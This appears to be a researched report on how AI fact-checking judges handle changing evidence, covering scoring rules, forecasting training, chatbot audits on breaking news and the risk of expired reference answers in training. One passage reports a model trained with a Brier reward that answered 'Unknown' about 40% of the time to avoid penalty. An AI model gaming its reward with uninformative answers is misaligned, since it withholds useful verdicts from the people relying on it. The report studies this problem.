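$$\frac{P(\text{replaced}\mid E)}{P(\text{in force}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{replaced})}{P(\text{in force})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{replaced})}{P(E\mid\text{in force})}$$

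GPT-5.5 reached this conclusion for 23 of the 24 unrecorded replacements and 8 of the 48 decoys, so the last fraction, the ratio of those two rates, is about 5.75. If a third of such documents have been replaced, as in the combined set of replacements and decoys, the probability that a document has been replaced, given this conclusion, is 74%. If only 5% have been replaced, the probability is 23%. GPT-5.5's reading should therefore override the record when the record is very incomplete, but when the record is nearly complete, the reading is only a reason to check further.

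Pham Van and Tran built a system along these lines. It prompts the model several times for what it learned about the supplied facts, treats statements that recur as more reliable, and takes $\pi$ as a setting. With $\pi$ set to the true share, it beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong contexts, by up to 26 points. Someone using it on real documents would have to estimate that share. The gains also disappeared when the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

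### A policy for each kind of change

The right policy depends on why the source and the judge's memory differ.

| Kind of change | What the judge should rely on | When to keep the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| World change | Reliable evidence that applies on the as-of date | The new source describes a different period, or the as-of date is before the change |
| Evidence change | All the evidence public by the as-of date, weighted by its strength | The new source adds little, or repeats evidence the judge already has |
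| Criterion change | The standard that the claim specifies or that applied at that time and place | The claim uses the older standard |

When a question concerns a date after the judge's knowledge cutoff, the judge should normally trust a reliable, dated source over its memory, because its training can't have included changes since then. For example, a page naming the new mayor of Paris should outweigh the judge's memory that Anne Hidalgo is mayor. For a date before the cutoff, memory deserves more weight, and a recent page should override it only if the page covers that date. A judge that hasn't searched may repeat an outdated answer without noticing, because it has no source to contradict its memory.

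When new evidence appears, a judge should add it to what it already knows and adjust its confidence according to the strength of that evidence. The machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis justified an immediate reversal, however firmly a model had learned the opposite. One small trial of probiotics would justify a slight change in confidence. A health agency's change of position without new data should barely affect the verdict on the underlying claim.

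When a criterion has changed, the source and the judge's memory may both be right, as with the old and new thresholds for high blood pressure. The judge should find out which standard the claim refers to, and give both answers if the claim doesn't make this clear.

When the record is incomplete, another precaution is to have a program look up the recorded replacements while the judge at first reads only the texts. In Shah and colleagues' test, the lookup would find 24 of the 48 faults. GPT-5.5 would find 23 more by reading the texts, but it would also raise eight false alarms. A person or a further search could check these 31 disagreements between the judge and the lookup. Gemma would gain the most, because the two steps together would find 37 faults, compared with the 29 it caught when it saw the incomplete record with a warning.

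A grader that uses reference answers can likewise decide first whether an answer matches the reference, then report separately whether the reference still seems right. This keeps the benchmark's scores comparable and gives its maintainers a list of reference answers to check.

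## How should verdicts be worded, scored and trained when they may change?

Some verdict formats leave out what a reader most needs to know. The table shows four verdicts a judge could give in December 2026 on the claim that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The 20% in the table is invented, because no calculation supports a particular number.

| Format | Verdict | What the reader can't tell from it |
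|---|---|---|
| True or false | "False." | Whether someone disproved the claim or nobody has proved it |
| Missing-evidence label | "Not enough evidence." | Which way the evidence leans |
| Probability | "20% likely." | How much evidence lies behind the number |
| Dated verdict | "Unproved as of 5 December 2026. Most published science favours an animal origin, partly because early cases clustered around a market selling live wildlife. Finding an infected animal from that market would weaken the claim. Records of a closely related virus in a Wuhan laboratory would strengthen it." | How likely the claim is, unless the judge adds a number |

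A dated verdict takes longer to read, but readers and any program that rechecks old verdicts can use it to identify which news should prompt another check. For a settled claim, such as that drinking bleach cures COVID-19, "false" is enough.

"Not enough evidence" can also hide a problem with the claim itself. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight people examine 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. The annotators agreed that properly assessing at least half of the claims required a web search. In most of the datasets, more than a quarter of the claims were too vague to check even with a search. One example is "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't identify the senator. More evidence won't help with such a claim, so a judge needs a separate label for it, or should ask who the senator is.

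### How readers respond to doubt and corrections

In five experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as fact-checkers may fear. They showed people figures, such as unemployment numbers, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly. Trust fell more when people were told only that the true number might be higher or lower.

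*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found that when a news outlet corrected a story, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. Psychologists have also found that people often keep reasoning from a false statement after they accept its correction, and that an alternative explanation helps them stop. A corrected verdict should therefore explain what the evidence now supports, not just withdraw the old verdict.

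These results support stating real doubt at the start, preferably with a number, but not hedging about everything. An overconfident verdict may later need a correction that reduces trust. The experiments used news figures and news stories, so readers may respond differently to an AI judge whose verdict changes every few weeks.

### The Brier score

If a judge gives probabilities, developers need a score that makes honesty its best policy. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts in 1950. Let $p$ be the judge's probability that a claim is true, and let $y$ be 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The penalty is

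$$(p-y)^2$$

VeriTaS uses the same rule on a scale twice as wide, which makes its penalties four times as large.

Suppose the evidence warrants 30%, meaning that about 30 of every 100 claims with evidence like this turn out true.

| Judge's answer | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.00 = 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
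| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty, and this holds for any warranted probability $q$:

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ comes from the uncertainty in the evidence, and the judge can't reduce it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when the judge answers $q$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If the error weren't squared and the penalty were just the distance between $p$ and $y$, the expected penalty in the example would be $0.3+0.4p$, and the judge would do best by answering 0%.

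Calibration is a weaker test. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the claims it rates 30% likely turn out to be true. One claim can't show this, so researchers group many answers by stated probability and average the gaps between those probabilities and the observed rates. But *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a judge can have no calibration error while giving every claim the same probability, equal to the overall share of true claims. Such a judge can't help tell true claims from false ones.

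### Lucky guesses and endless caution

On a single claim, the Brier score can still reward luck. If the evidence warrants a probability of 30%, the claim is false 70% of the time, and in those cases a judge that said 0% scores better than one that said 30%. Over ten such independent claims, the overconfident judge has a 15% chance of the better total, but over 50 its chance is below 1%. Luck takes more claims to average out when the claims are related, like the three conjectures about algorithms that AI systems refuted in October 2026.

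Scoring a judge only against what the evidence warranted at the time has the opposite weakness, because the judge can do well by always answering "ambiguous", as in LiveFact. If a claim stays disputed for years, the judge can keep its high score without resolving anything. Someone also has to decide what the evidence warranted, and that person may make the same mistakes as the experts.

One solution is to ask about the same claim on several dates and score every answer against the eventual outcome. If the claim turns out to be true, a judge that always answers 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. A judge that answers 30%, then 60%, then 95% as evidence arrives has an average penalty of about 0.22, even though its first answer rated the claim as probably false.

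*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interprets such scores by dividing a forecaster's avoidable loss into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding relevant evidence that was public on the date, such as a court ruling. The reporting gap is the loss from giving the wrong probability for the evidence it did find, as when an AI judge reads the ruling and still answers 50%. Better search can reduce the information gap but not the reporting gap.

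### Labels fixed at collection and labels with dates

Most developers train a judge on labels assigned once, during data collection. This is cheap, but the data doesn't show the judge which labels were correct only on the date they were assigned. Thibault and colleagues found dates in only a small fraction of the datasets they collected.

An as-of label records the date for which it holds. A developer could use the history of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to make two training examples about subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT. The right verdict is "not enough evidence" with evidence up to January 2024, and "supported" with evidence up to December 2026. Both labels stay correct, and training on both teaches the judge to answer from the evidence.

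Ma and colleagues store a similar record with each of their forecasting questions. It gives a resolution time, when the answer becomes known, and an earlier prediction cutoff. The model may not use evidence from after the cutoff. When a new model arrives, their program can use these dates to leave out questions whose answers the model may already know.

As-of labels take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to work out what the evidence supported on each date. A market price from that date is an easier substitute. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says prices are easier to train on than outcomes because they are less random, but that they have "limits and biases". Results improved after a switch to real outcomes, though the training set-up changed at about the same time.

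Past frequencies can also serve as labels. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during an American football game. Basing the reward on the game's actual result failed, partly because one result is weak evidence of the true chance. They instead based it on the share of past teams in similar positions that had gone on to win. With this reward, a model with 7 billion weights became as well calibrated as the betting market. The method needs many similar cases, and a question such as the origin of a pandemic has too few.

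### Rewards that depend on later outcomes

Waiting for the outcome removes the need for human labels. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a model reads news published up to a cutoff and estimates the probability of a later event. A second model, which can read later articles, determines what happened. The training method then compares several forecasts of the same event.

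Suppose the model makes four forecasts of the same event, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.30. Training makes the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts more likely, because their penalties are below average, and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. If the event doesn't happen, the adjustments go the other way. Over thousands of events, the model should learn to give probabilities that match how often such events happen.

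Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025, then tested it on later questions, including 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The original Brier score was hardly better than that of always answering 50%. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large. The team reports that every training event came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Qwen3's developer has not published a cutoff date, so some of the outcomes may already have been in its pretraining data.

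Which score is used matters less than whether it rewards honesty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scores on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. The table shows three of the five. Its last row is calculated for a judge that always answers 28.5%, the share of test questions whose answer was yes.

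| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Trained with the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Trained with a score focused on probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| Always answers 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 |

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. The two did about equally well here, and the small differences varied when the team repeated training. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic reports that the Brier score made training more stable. Its model improved from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. But the training questions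 ran until December 2025 and the test questions came from spring 2025, so the model may have learned during training how some of the tested events turned out.

GRPO, a common training method, can undo the benefit of a proper score because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change the probability the model learns to report. If the evidence warrants 30% and the model's forecasts are all close to 30%, their formula gives a target of about 16%, so training would push the model towards overconfidence. Several teams, including Ye's, leave the division out.

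Ye and colleagues also trained on several dates per event, which gave better results than training on one. The model searched for its own evidence on each date. Their training set had 1,028 events and 3,965 event-date pairs. On later events, GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and its top choice was right for 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. These questions often had more than two possible answers, so the Brier scores aren't comparable with those for yes/no questions. Dividing the probability equally among the answers would score 0.771.

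### When caution pays too well

An outcome-based reward could teach a judge to give safe, uninformative answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions, such as who would be the next prime minister of Ukraine, and to give the probability that each answer was right. When the reward was based on the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

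The reward was $1-(1-p)^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the model's stated probability of being right. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it reports 10%, its expected reward is only 0.01, compared with 0 for "Unknown" at 0%. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer, which raises the expected reward for the guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on $p$, so reporting the true probability still maximizes the expected reward. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. A reward for right answers alone damaged calibration because it didn't reward accurate probabilities.

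The better calibration carried over to three tests of general knowledge and reasoning that involve no forecasting. This matters for a judge because most claims it checks are about the past or present.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested the same worry on claims about whether programs would give the right outputs. After 12 rounds of training on checked outcomes, calibration error had fallen by 40%, and the measure of how well the probabilities separated true claims from false ones had doubled. So rewarding outcomes doesn't have to produce vague answers, though program outputs are much easier to check than most public claims.

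### Claims that never resolve

The simplest way to handle an unresolved claim is to drop it. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on live questions, adding 500 new ones each evening and checking for answers the next. The models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days. But on average 36% of the questions had no available answer at the check, and the team discarded them. Checking again a few days later would have saved some of them.

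Dropping unresolved claims biases training towards claims that are easy to settle. A judge trained only on those may become too confident about harder ones, such as claims about the origin of a virus or a politician's private motives. The bias can also favour one answer. A search for an infected animal can prove that one existed but can hardly prove that none did, so a dataset of resolved claims would contain mostly successful searches.

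Researchers have tried scoring answers to unresolved questions against other people's opinions. *ForecastBench* (2024) scores forecasts on market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast until the question resolves. In reciprocal scoring, people earn more when their estimates are close to the median of a group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which reciprocal scoring led to slightly less accurate estimates than scoring against real outcomes, but the difference was not significant. Participants had to match expert forecasters, and may have expected those experts to be nearly right. Agreement is weaker evidence among AI judges, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

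For a claim that may never resolve, such as one about the virus's origin, developers can use an as-of label based on expert assessment and record how much the experts disagreed. They can also ask related questions that will resolve, such as whether China will release the early genetic sequences by the end of 2027. A good score on these questions shows that a judge follows the subject well, but not that it is right about the origin.

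### Judging a statement by whether it was negligent

People who hold a deployed judge responsible for individual statements also need a standard for when an error deserves blame. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time. Evaluators may use everything known today to decide whether a statement was likely to be false, but they assess negligence by considering what information the system could easily have obtained and what AI systems of that date could understand.

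In January 2024, a judge that called a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT unlikely would have been mistaken but not negligent. A judge that said such an algorithm had been proven impossible would have been negligent, because a search would have shown that there was no proof. In December 2026, a judge with a search tool is negligent if it names Anne Hidalgo as the current mayor of Paris. If the judge has no search tool but its developer should have provided one, Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible.

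One objection is that someone has to define negligence, including how likely an error must be, how long a judge should search and which sources it should believe. Evans and colleagues suggest comparing a statement with what other AI systems would say in the same situation. This makes the decision less arbitrary, but if every system has learned the same error, none of them will look negligent.

Evans and colleagues also take seriously the risk that political interests could take control of the evaluation. Even honest evaluators can make a standard too strict. In February 2021, evaluators who relied on the same health organisations as Facebook might have called it negligent to suggest that the coronavirus was engineered. Evans and colleagues propose treating many decisions as provisional, reviewing them continually and, where possible, reversing penalties that turn out to be wrong. They would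 also let an AI system express any view with suitable caveats. For example, it could have said that the virus might have been engineered, while making clear that most virologists disagreed. These safeguards limit the damage from a bad decision, but evaluators would still decide which caveats are suitable.

The standard also makes hedging the safest choice, since lowering a statement's confidence never makes it more negligent. Evans and colleagues expect users to avoid systems that add too many caveats. The Brier score penalises excessive doubt directly. When the evidence warrants 95%, a judge that answers 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for answering 95%. Developers could therefore use the negligence standard to identify the worst individual statements and the Brier score to measure a judge's performance over many claims.

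## How do AI fact-checkers perform on breaking news?

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents said they asked chatbots about the news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The year before, the figure was 7% overall and 15% among people under 25, according to a European Broadcasting Union release (EBU, 2025). Most of these chatbots can search the web, but in the first hours of a story a search may return little except rumours and early reports.

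### Before and after a fact-check appears

Over five months, the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok (the chatbot built into the social network X) about fake content and false claims, before and after publishing its own fact-checks. It recorded 39 major errors. Some answers improved after the fact-checks came out, but others stayed wrong, and Grok made a new error.

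The results show that a chatbot can answer incorrectly even when a fact-check has been published. They can't be used to estimate how often chatbots get the news wrong, because the 39 errors are a count rather than a rate and Full Fact chose material that was already misleading people.

Images were a particular problem. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* covers an image that spread after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a broken aircraft window. The incident was real, but the image was AI-generated and didn't match photographs of the damage. Most of the models classified the image as real. Searching for news of the incident would have confirmed that it happened, but not where the image came from.

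Google Lens, a tool for searching with an image, made a similar mistake after a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon in England. Its AI overview linked a video to the attack, although Full Fact found that the clip was almost certainly AI-generated. Full Fact also searched with a still from a video that supposedly showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover. The overview placed the scene in Dover, even though the footage appeared to show a beach in Goa, India, and Full Fact had already debunked the claim. To use the debunk, the system would have had to connect the still with an article about the video. Google argued that its overviews were not the source of the problem.

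A before-and-after comparison also can't show that the fact-check caused a correction. Other outlets may have covered the claim in the meantime, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

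### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the claim was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and got 180 answers.

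NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery. Russia had shelled the monastery in June, and pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine.

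NPR used a more lenient test for the comparison with search engines. An AI answer failed only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated it uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, though they still debunked most of the claims. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims they covered, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half.

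Some answers included the right caution but put it where few readers would see it. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask questions like these.

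The sample is small, with each narrative accounting for 12 of the 180 answers. If one narrative had fooled every chatbot in both wordings, the debunk rate would have fallen by almost seven points. NewsGuard had also already fact-checked every narrative, so the test shows how chatbots handle recent propaganda but not how they would have done in the hour it appeared.

### Why NewsGuard's failure rates vary

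NewsGuard's own audits produced less stable results. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, leading chatbots repeated a false claim or declined to answer 40% of the time. That rate fell to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

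The January audit used only ten claims, so each one counted for a tenth of the score. New claims in each round can move the rate a lot even if the chatbots stay the same. NewsGuard also writes some of its prompts as a person trying to produce misinformation would, while NPR's questions came from an ordinary user, so the two sets of results measure different risks.

How an audit treats refusals matters even more. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But as NewsGuard explains, refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same period, so the share of responses that debunked the claims also rose, from 51% to 65%.

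Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable when a claim is provably false and the evidence is easy to find. But in the first hour of a news story, refusing to give a verdict may be the best response.

### How broadcasters graded news answers

The EBU and the BBC tested AI assistants on ordinary news questions instead of known falsehoods. They published their latest round in October 2025, and the EBU was still citing the results in July 2026. According to DW (2025), Germany's international broadcaster, media organisations from 18 countries collected about 3,000 answers from four assistants to questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" Journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

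DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports significant issues in 45% of answers from four AI assistants. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%. In one German test, an assistant said Olaf Scholz was chancellor about a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. If all four assistants gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged around 35%.

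The BBC's first study, in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers. The second round found them in 45%, but that drop isn't a good measure of progress because the round added other broadcasters and languages. The EBU and BBC instead compare the BBC's own results, where the rate fell from 51% to 37% in eight months, a clear improvement. The answers in that 37% weren't necessarily false, since an answer can be accurate and cite the wrong source.

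### Grok and the killing of Charlie Kirk

The killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university in September 2025 shows how quickly the verdict that the evidence supports can change. Officials announced most of the developments, so we can compare Grok's answers with what was known at the time.

| Time in Utah | What became public | Warranted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September, about 12:20 pm | Someone shoots Kirk at an outdoor event, and videos spread within minutes. | "Kirk has been shot": supported. "Kirk is dead": not enough evidence. |
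| About 2:40 pm | President Trump announces that Kirk has died. | "Kirk is dead": supported. |
| About 4:20 pm | The FBI director announces that the suspect is in custody. | "The suspect is in custody": supported, on one official's word. |
| About 6 pm | The FBI director announces that this person has been released. | "The suspect is in custody": refuted. |
| 12 September, morning | Officials name a different man, who is now under arrest. | "Police have arrested a suspect": supported. Whether he is guilty is for a court to decide. |

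After Charlie Kirk was shot, Grok told users who asked about a video of the shooting that the video was an edited meme and that Kirk was fine. CBS News found that Grok also described reports of his death as conflicting after officials had confirmed it. In ten other posts, Grok identified the wrong person as the suspect before officials had released a name. It eventually posted a correction, but by then that person's name and face were spreading on X.

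Grok was slow to accept the evidence of the death, yet it named suspects during the nearly two days when the right verdict on any name was "not enough evidence". More caution would have prevented the false accusations, but Grok might still have kept calling the death unconfirmed. It needed to check for official statements each time somebody asked, and to separate what those statements had settled from what they had left open.

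The claim about custody would have misled even a careful judge. It had good official support at 5 pm but was wrong an hour later. A verdict that gave the time and named the FBI director as its source would have remained an accurate record of what was known, and a reader at 7 pm could have seen that it needed checking again.

### Mistakes about wars

Chatbots have made similar mistakes during armed conflicts. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes how people turned to them during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and encountered more falsehoods. Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Grok had to answer a question about the past, since the video existed before the conflict began, but nobody had yet connected it with the new claim.

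A month later, a claim spread that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed this, and six repeated the claim as fact. The X accounts of Grok and the AI search company Perplexity also told users it was true, with Perplexity's referring to "multiple credible reports". But if those reports all relied on the same reading of the same flight data, they were only one piece of evidence, like the health agencies' matching statements on the origin of COVID-19.

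### Community Notes written by AI

X also has a slower system called Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. Since July 2025, X has also let outside developers run AI programs that draft notes, at first only for posts on which users had requested one. Only human contributors can rate notes, which they mark as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and AI drafts have to meet the same standard as human ones.

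A simple majority isn't enough to publish a note, because one political side could then outvote the other. The basic version of X's published algorithm predicts the rating that contributor $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ measures how generous the contributor is, and $f_u f_n$ measures how well the contributor's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures the note's helpfulness to people on both sides. X publishes the note if $i_n$ reaches about 0.40.

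Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.2, that all the raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and that half have a viewpoint of +1 and half of −1. With "helpful" worth 1 and "not helpful" worth 0, two invented notes would come out like this:

| | Average rating from one side | Average rating from the other | Slant $f_n$ | Helpfulness $i_n$ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
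| Note B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |

The real algorithm also pulls $i_n$ towards zero until enough ratings arrive, so a few early raters can't decide the outcome. This slows publication. AI can draft a note in seconds, but the note still has to wait for ratings from people who usually disagree. AI writers could add to the delay if they produce more drafts than volunteers have time to read.

Delay has been the main weakness of human-written notes. Thomas Renault and colleagues studied about 285,000 of them in 2024 and found that adding a note cut a post's later reposts by almost half. But they concluded that notes usually came too late to reduce the total spread by much.

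The best accuracy figure also comes from notes written before the AI programs joined. Matthew Allen and colleagues examined 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and rated 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Researchers had studied vaccines for years by then, so notes on events a few hours old may be less accurate. The rating system measures agreement, and people on both sides can agree on an early report that turns out to be wrong.

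A published note can disappear if later ratings lower its score, but X's rules fix a note's status after about two weeks. Contributors can't edit an ordinary note, so to fix a mistake, its author has to delete it or someone has to write a new one. In February 2026, X began testing collaborative notes, which an AI program drafts and then revises as contributors rate them and suggest changes. This makes it easier to correct a note while people are still paying attention to it, but if an investigation reaches a different conclusion three months later, someone still has to notice that the old note is wrong.

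### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the systems could find when somebody asked the question.

| Test | What a search could find | What counted against the system |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, August 2026 | No Full Fact article at first, then a published one | A major error |
| NPR, August 2026 | Weeks or months of coverage for many of the claims | Anything short of a full debunk, in the main results |
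| NewsGuard, 2025 and 2026 | Evidence that a claim spreading in the news was false | Repeating the claim and, in the 2025 failure rates, declining to answer |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Ordinary news coverage, some of it out of date | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing |

Once a debunk has been published, a model can check a claim by matching it to the debunk. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models relevant summaries of PolitiFact articles along with each claim. The best set-up reached a macro-F1 score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers concluded that models mainly lack access to the right information. That is probably correct for claims that PolitiFact has covered, but no such article exists on the morning of a new event.

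Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has similarly found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that they do much better when fact-checks enter their training data. NPR's own results may reflect the same problem, since Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did.

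The mix of claims in a test can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives the right verdict on 90% of claims that have a published debunk and 50% of those that don't. It would score 86% on a test where nine in ten claims have a debunk, and 54% on a test where only one in ten does. A good result on known propaganda therefore can't be used to predict accuracy during an attack or on election night.

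LiveFact controls what evidence is available by date, but its claims are artificial. A field test on real news could ask each system the same question every hour from the first report onwards and record when each important source appeared. The results would show how long a system takes to adopt a well-supported answer, and how often it gives an answer before the evidence supports it. Repeating each question several times within the hour would separate real updates from random variation.

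## What follows for AI systems that supervise other AI systems?

When an AI judge supervises another AI system, its verdicts may go straight into that system's training without anyone reading each one. An outdated judge can then pass its errors on to a newer model. By contrast, people who read a public fact-checker's verdicts can compare them with other sources.

### Where developers use judges

A judge can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely.

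AI judges also review longer work, such as another model's research report. For this work, the judge has to check the reasons as well as the conclusion, because a report can reach the right conclusion by relying on a repealed law. Prior and colleagues compared their AI judge with a legal expert on 192 answers, using a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.86 on whether the outcome was right, but 0.55 on whether the answer relied on the right provisions.

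A judge can also help a person assess a claim they can't check alone. This is part of scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weaker models can supervise systems that know more than they do.

### How training can reward the old answer

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 questions, and 20 of the reference answers are out of date. A model that gives the current answer every time scores 80, while one that repeats the old answers scores 100. The outdated model could get 19 of the other 80 questions wrong and still score higher, with 81 points, although only 61 of its answers would be correct today.

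The same thing happens within a single question. Suppose the model answers an expired question eight times, giving the current answer six times and the old one twice. Each current answer gets a reward of 0 and each old answer gets 1, so the average is 0.25. The training method GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives each old answer +1.73 and each current answer −0.58. Training therefore makes the old answer more likely, even though the model usually gave the right one.

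Twenty expired answers in 100 is a high share for a general set of questions. Figures that Jiang and colleagues published for TruthfulQA imply that about 7% of all its reference answers had expired, and the other four benchmarks had lower shares. A training set about officeholders could have a much higher share.

The effect also requires the judge to follow the reference. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 mostly did so, while GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched a false reference.

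The model must also sometimes produce the old answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "inactive" if the model never gives that answer. The model then learns nothing from the question, because every attempt gets the same reward. An "active" wrong label matches a mistake the model does make, so training reinforces the mistake.

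Researchers trained a small model on 800 mathematics problems, some with wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, it averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests if the wrong labels were inactive and 38.2% if they were active. With 90% wrong, it averaged 36.2% if they were inactive and 21.7% if they were active, which is below the untrained model's 24.8%. Expired answers are probably active more often than random errors, because they used to be correct and a model's training text may repeat them many times.

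*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Earlier research had suggested that models could learn almost as well from wrong answers, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that research were right. Zhu and Kang also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a set of database questions with human-written answers. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected set.

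None of these experiments used expired answers, so the size of that effect is still unknown. It may differ from the effect in mathematics, because a method learned from correctly labelled problems can help a model with mislabelled ones, whereas learning who is mayor of Paris doesn't help it name the mayor of Rome.

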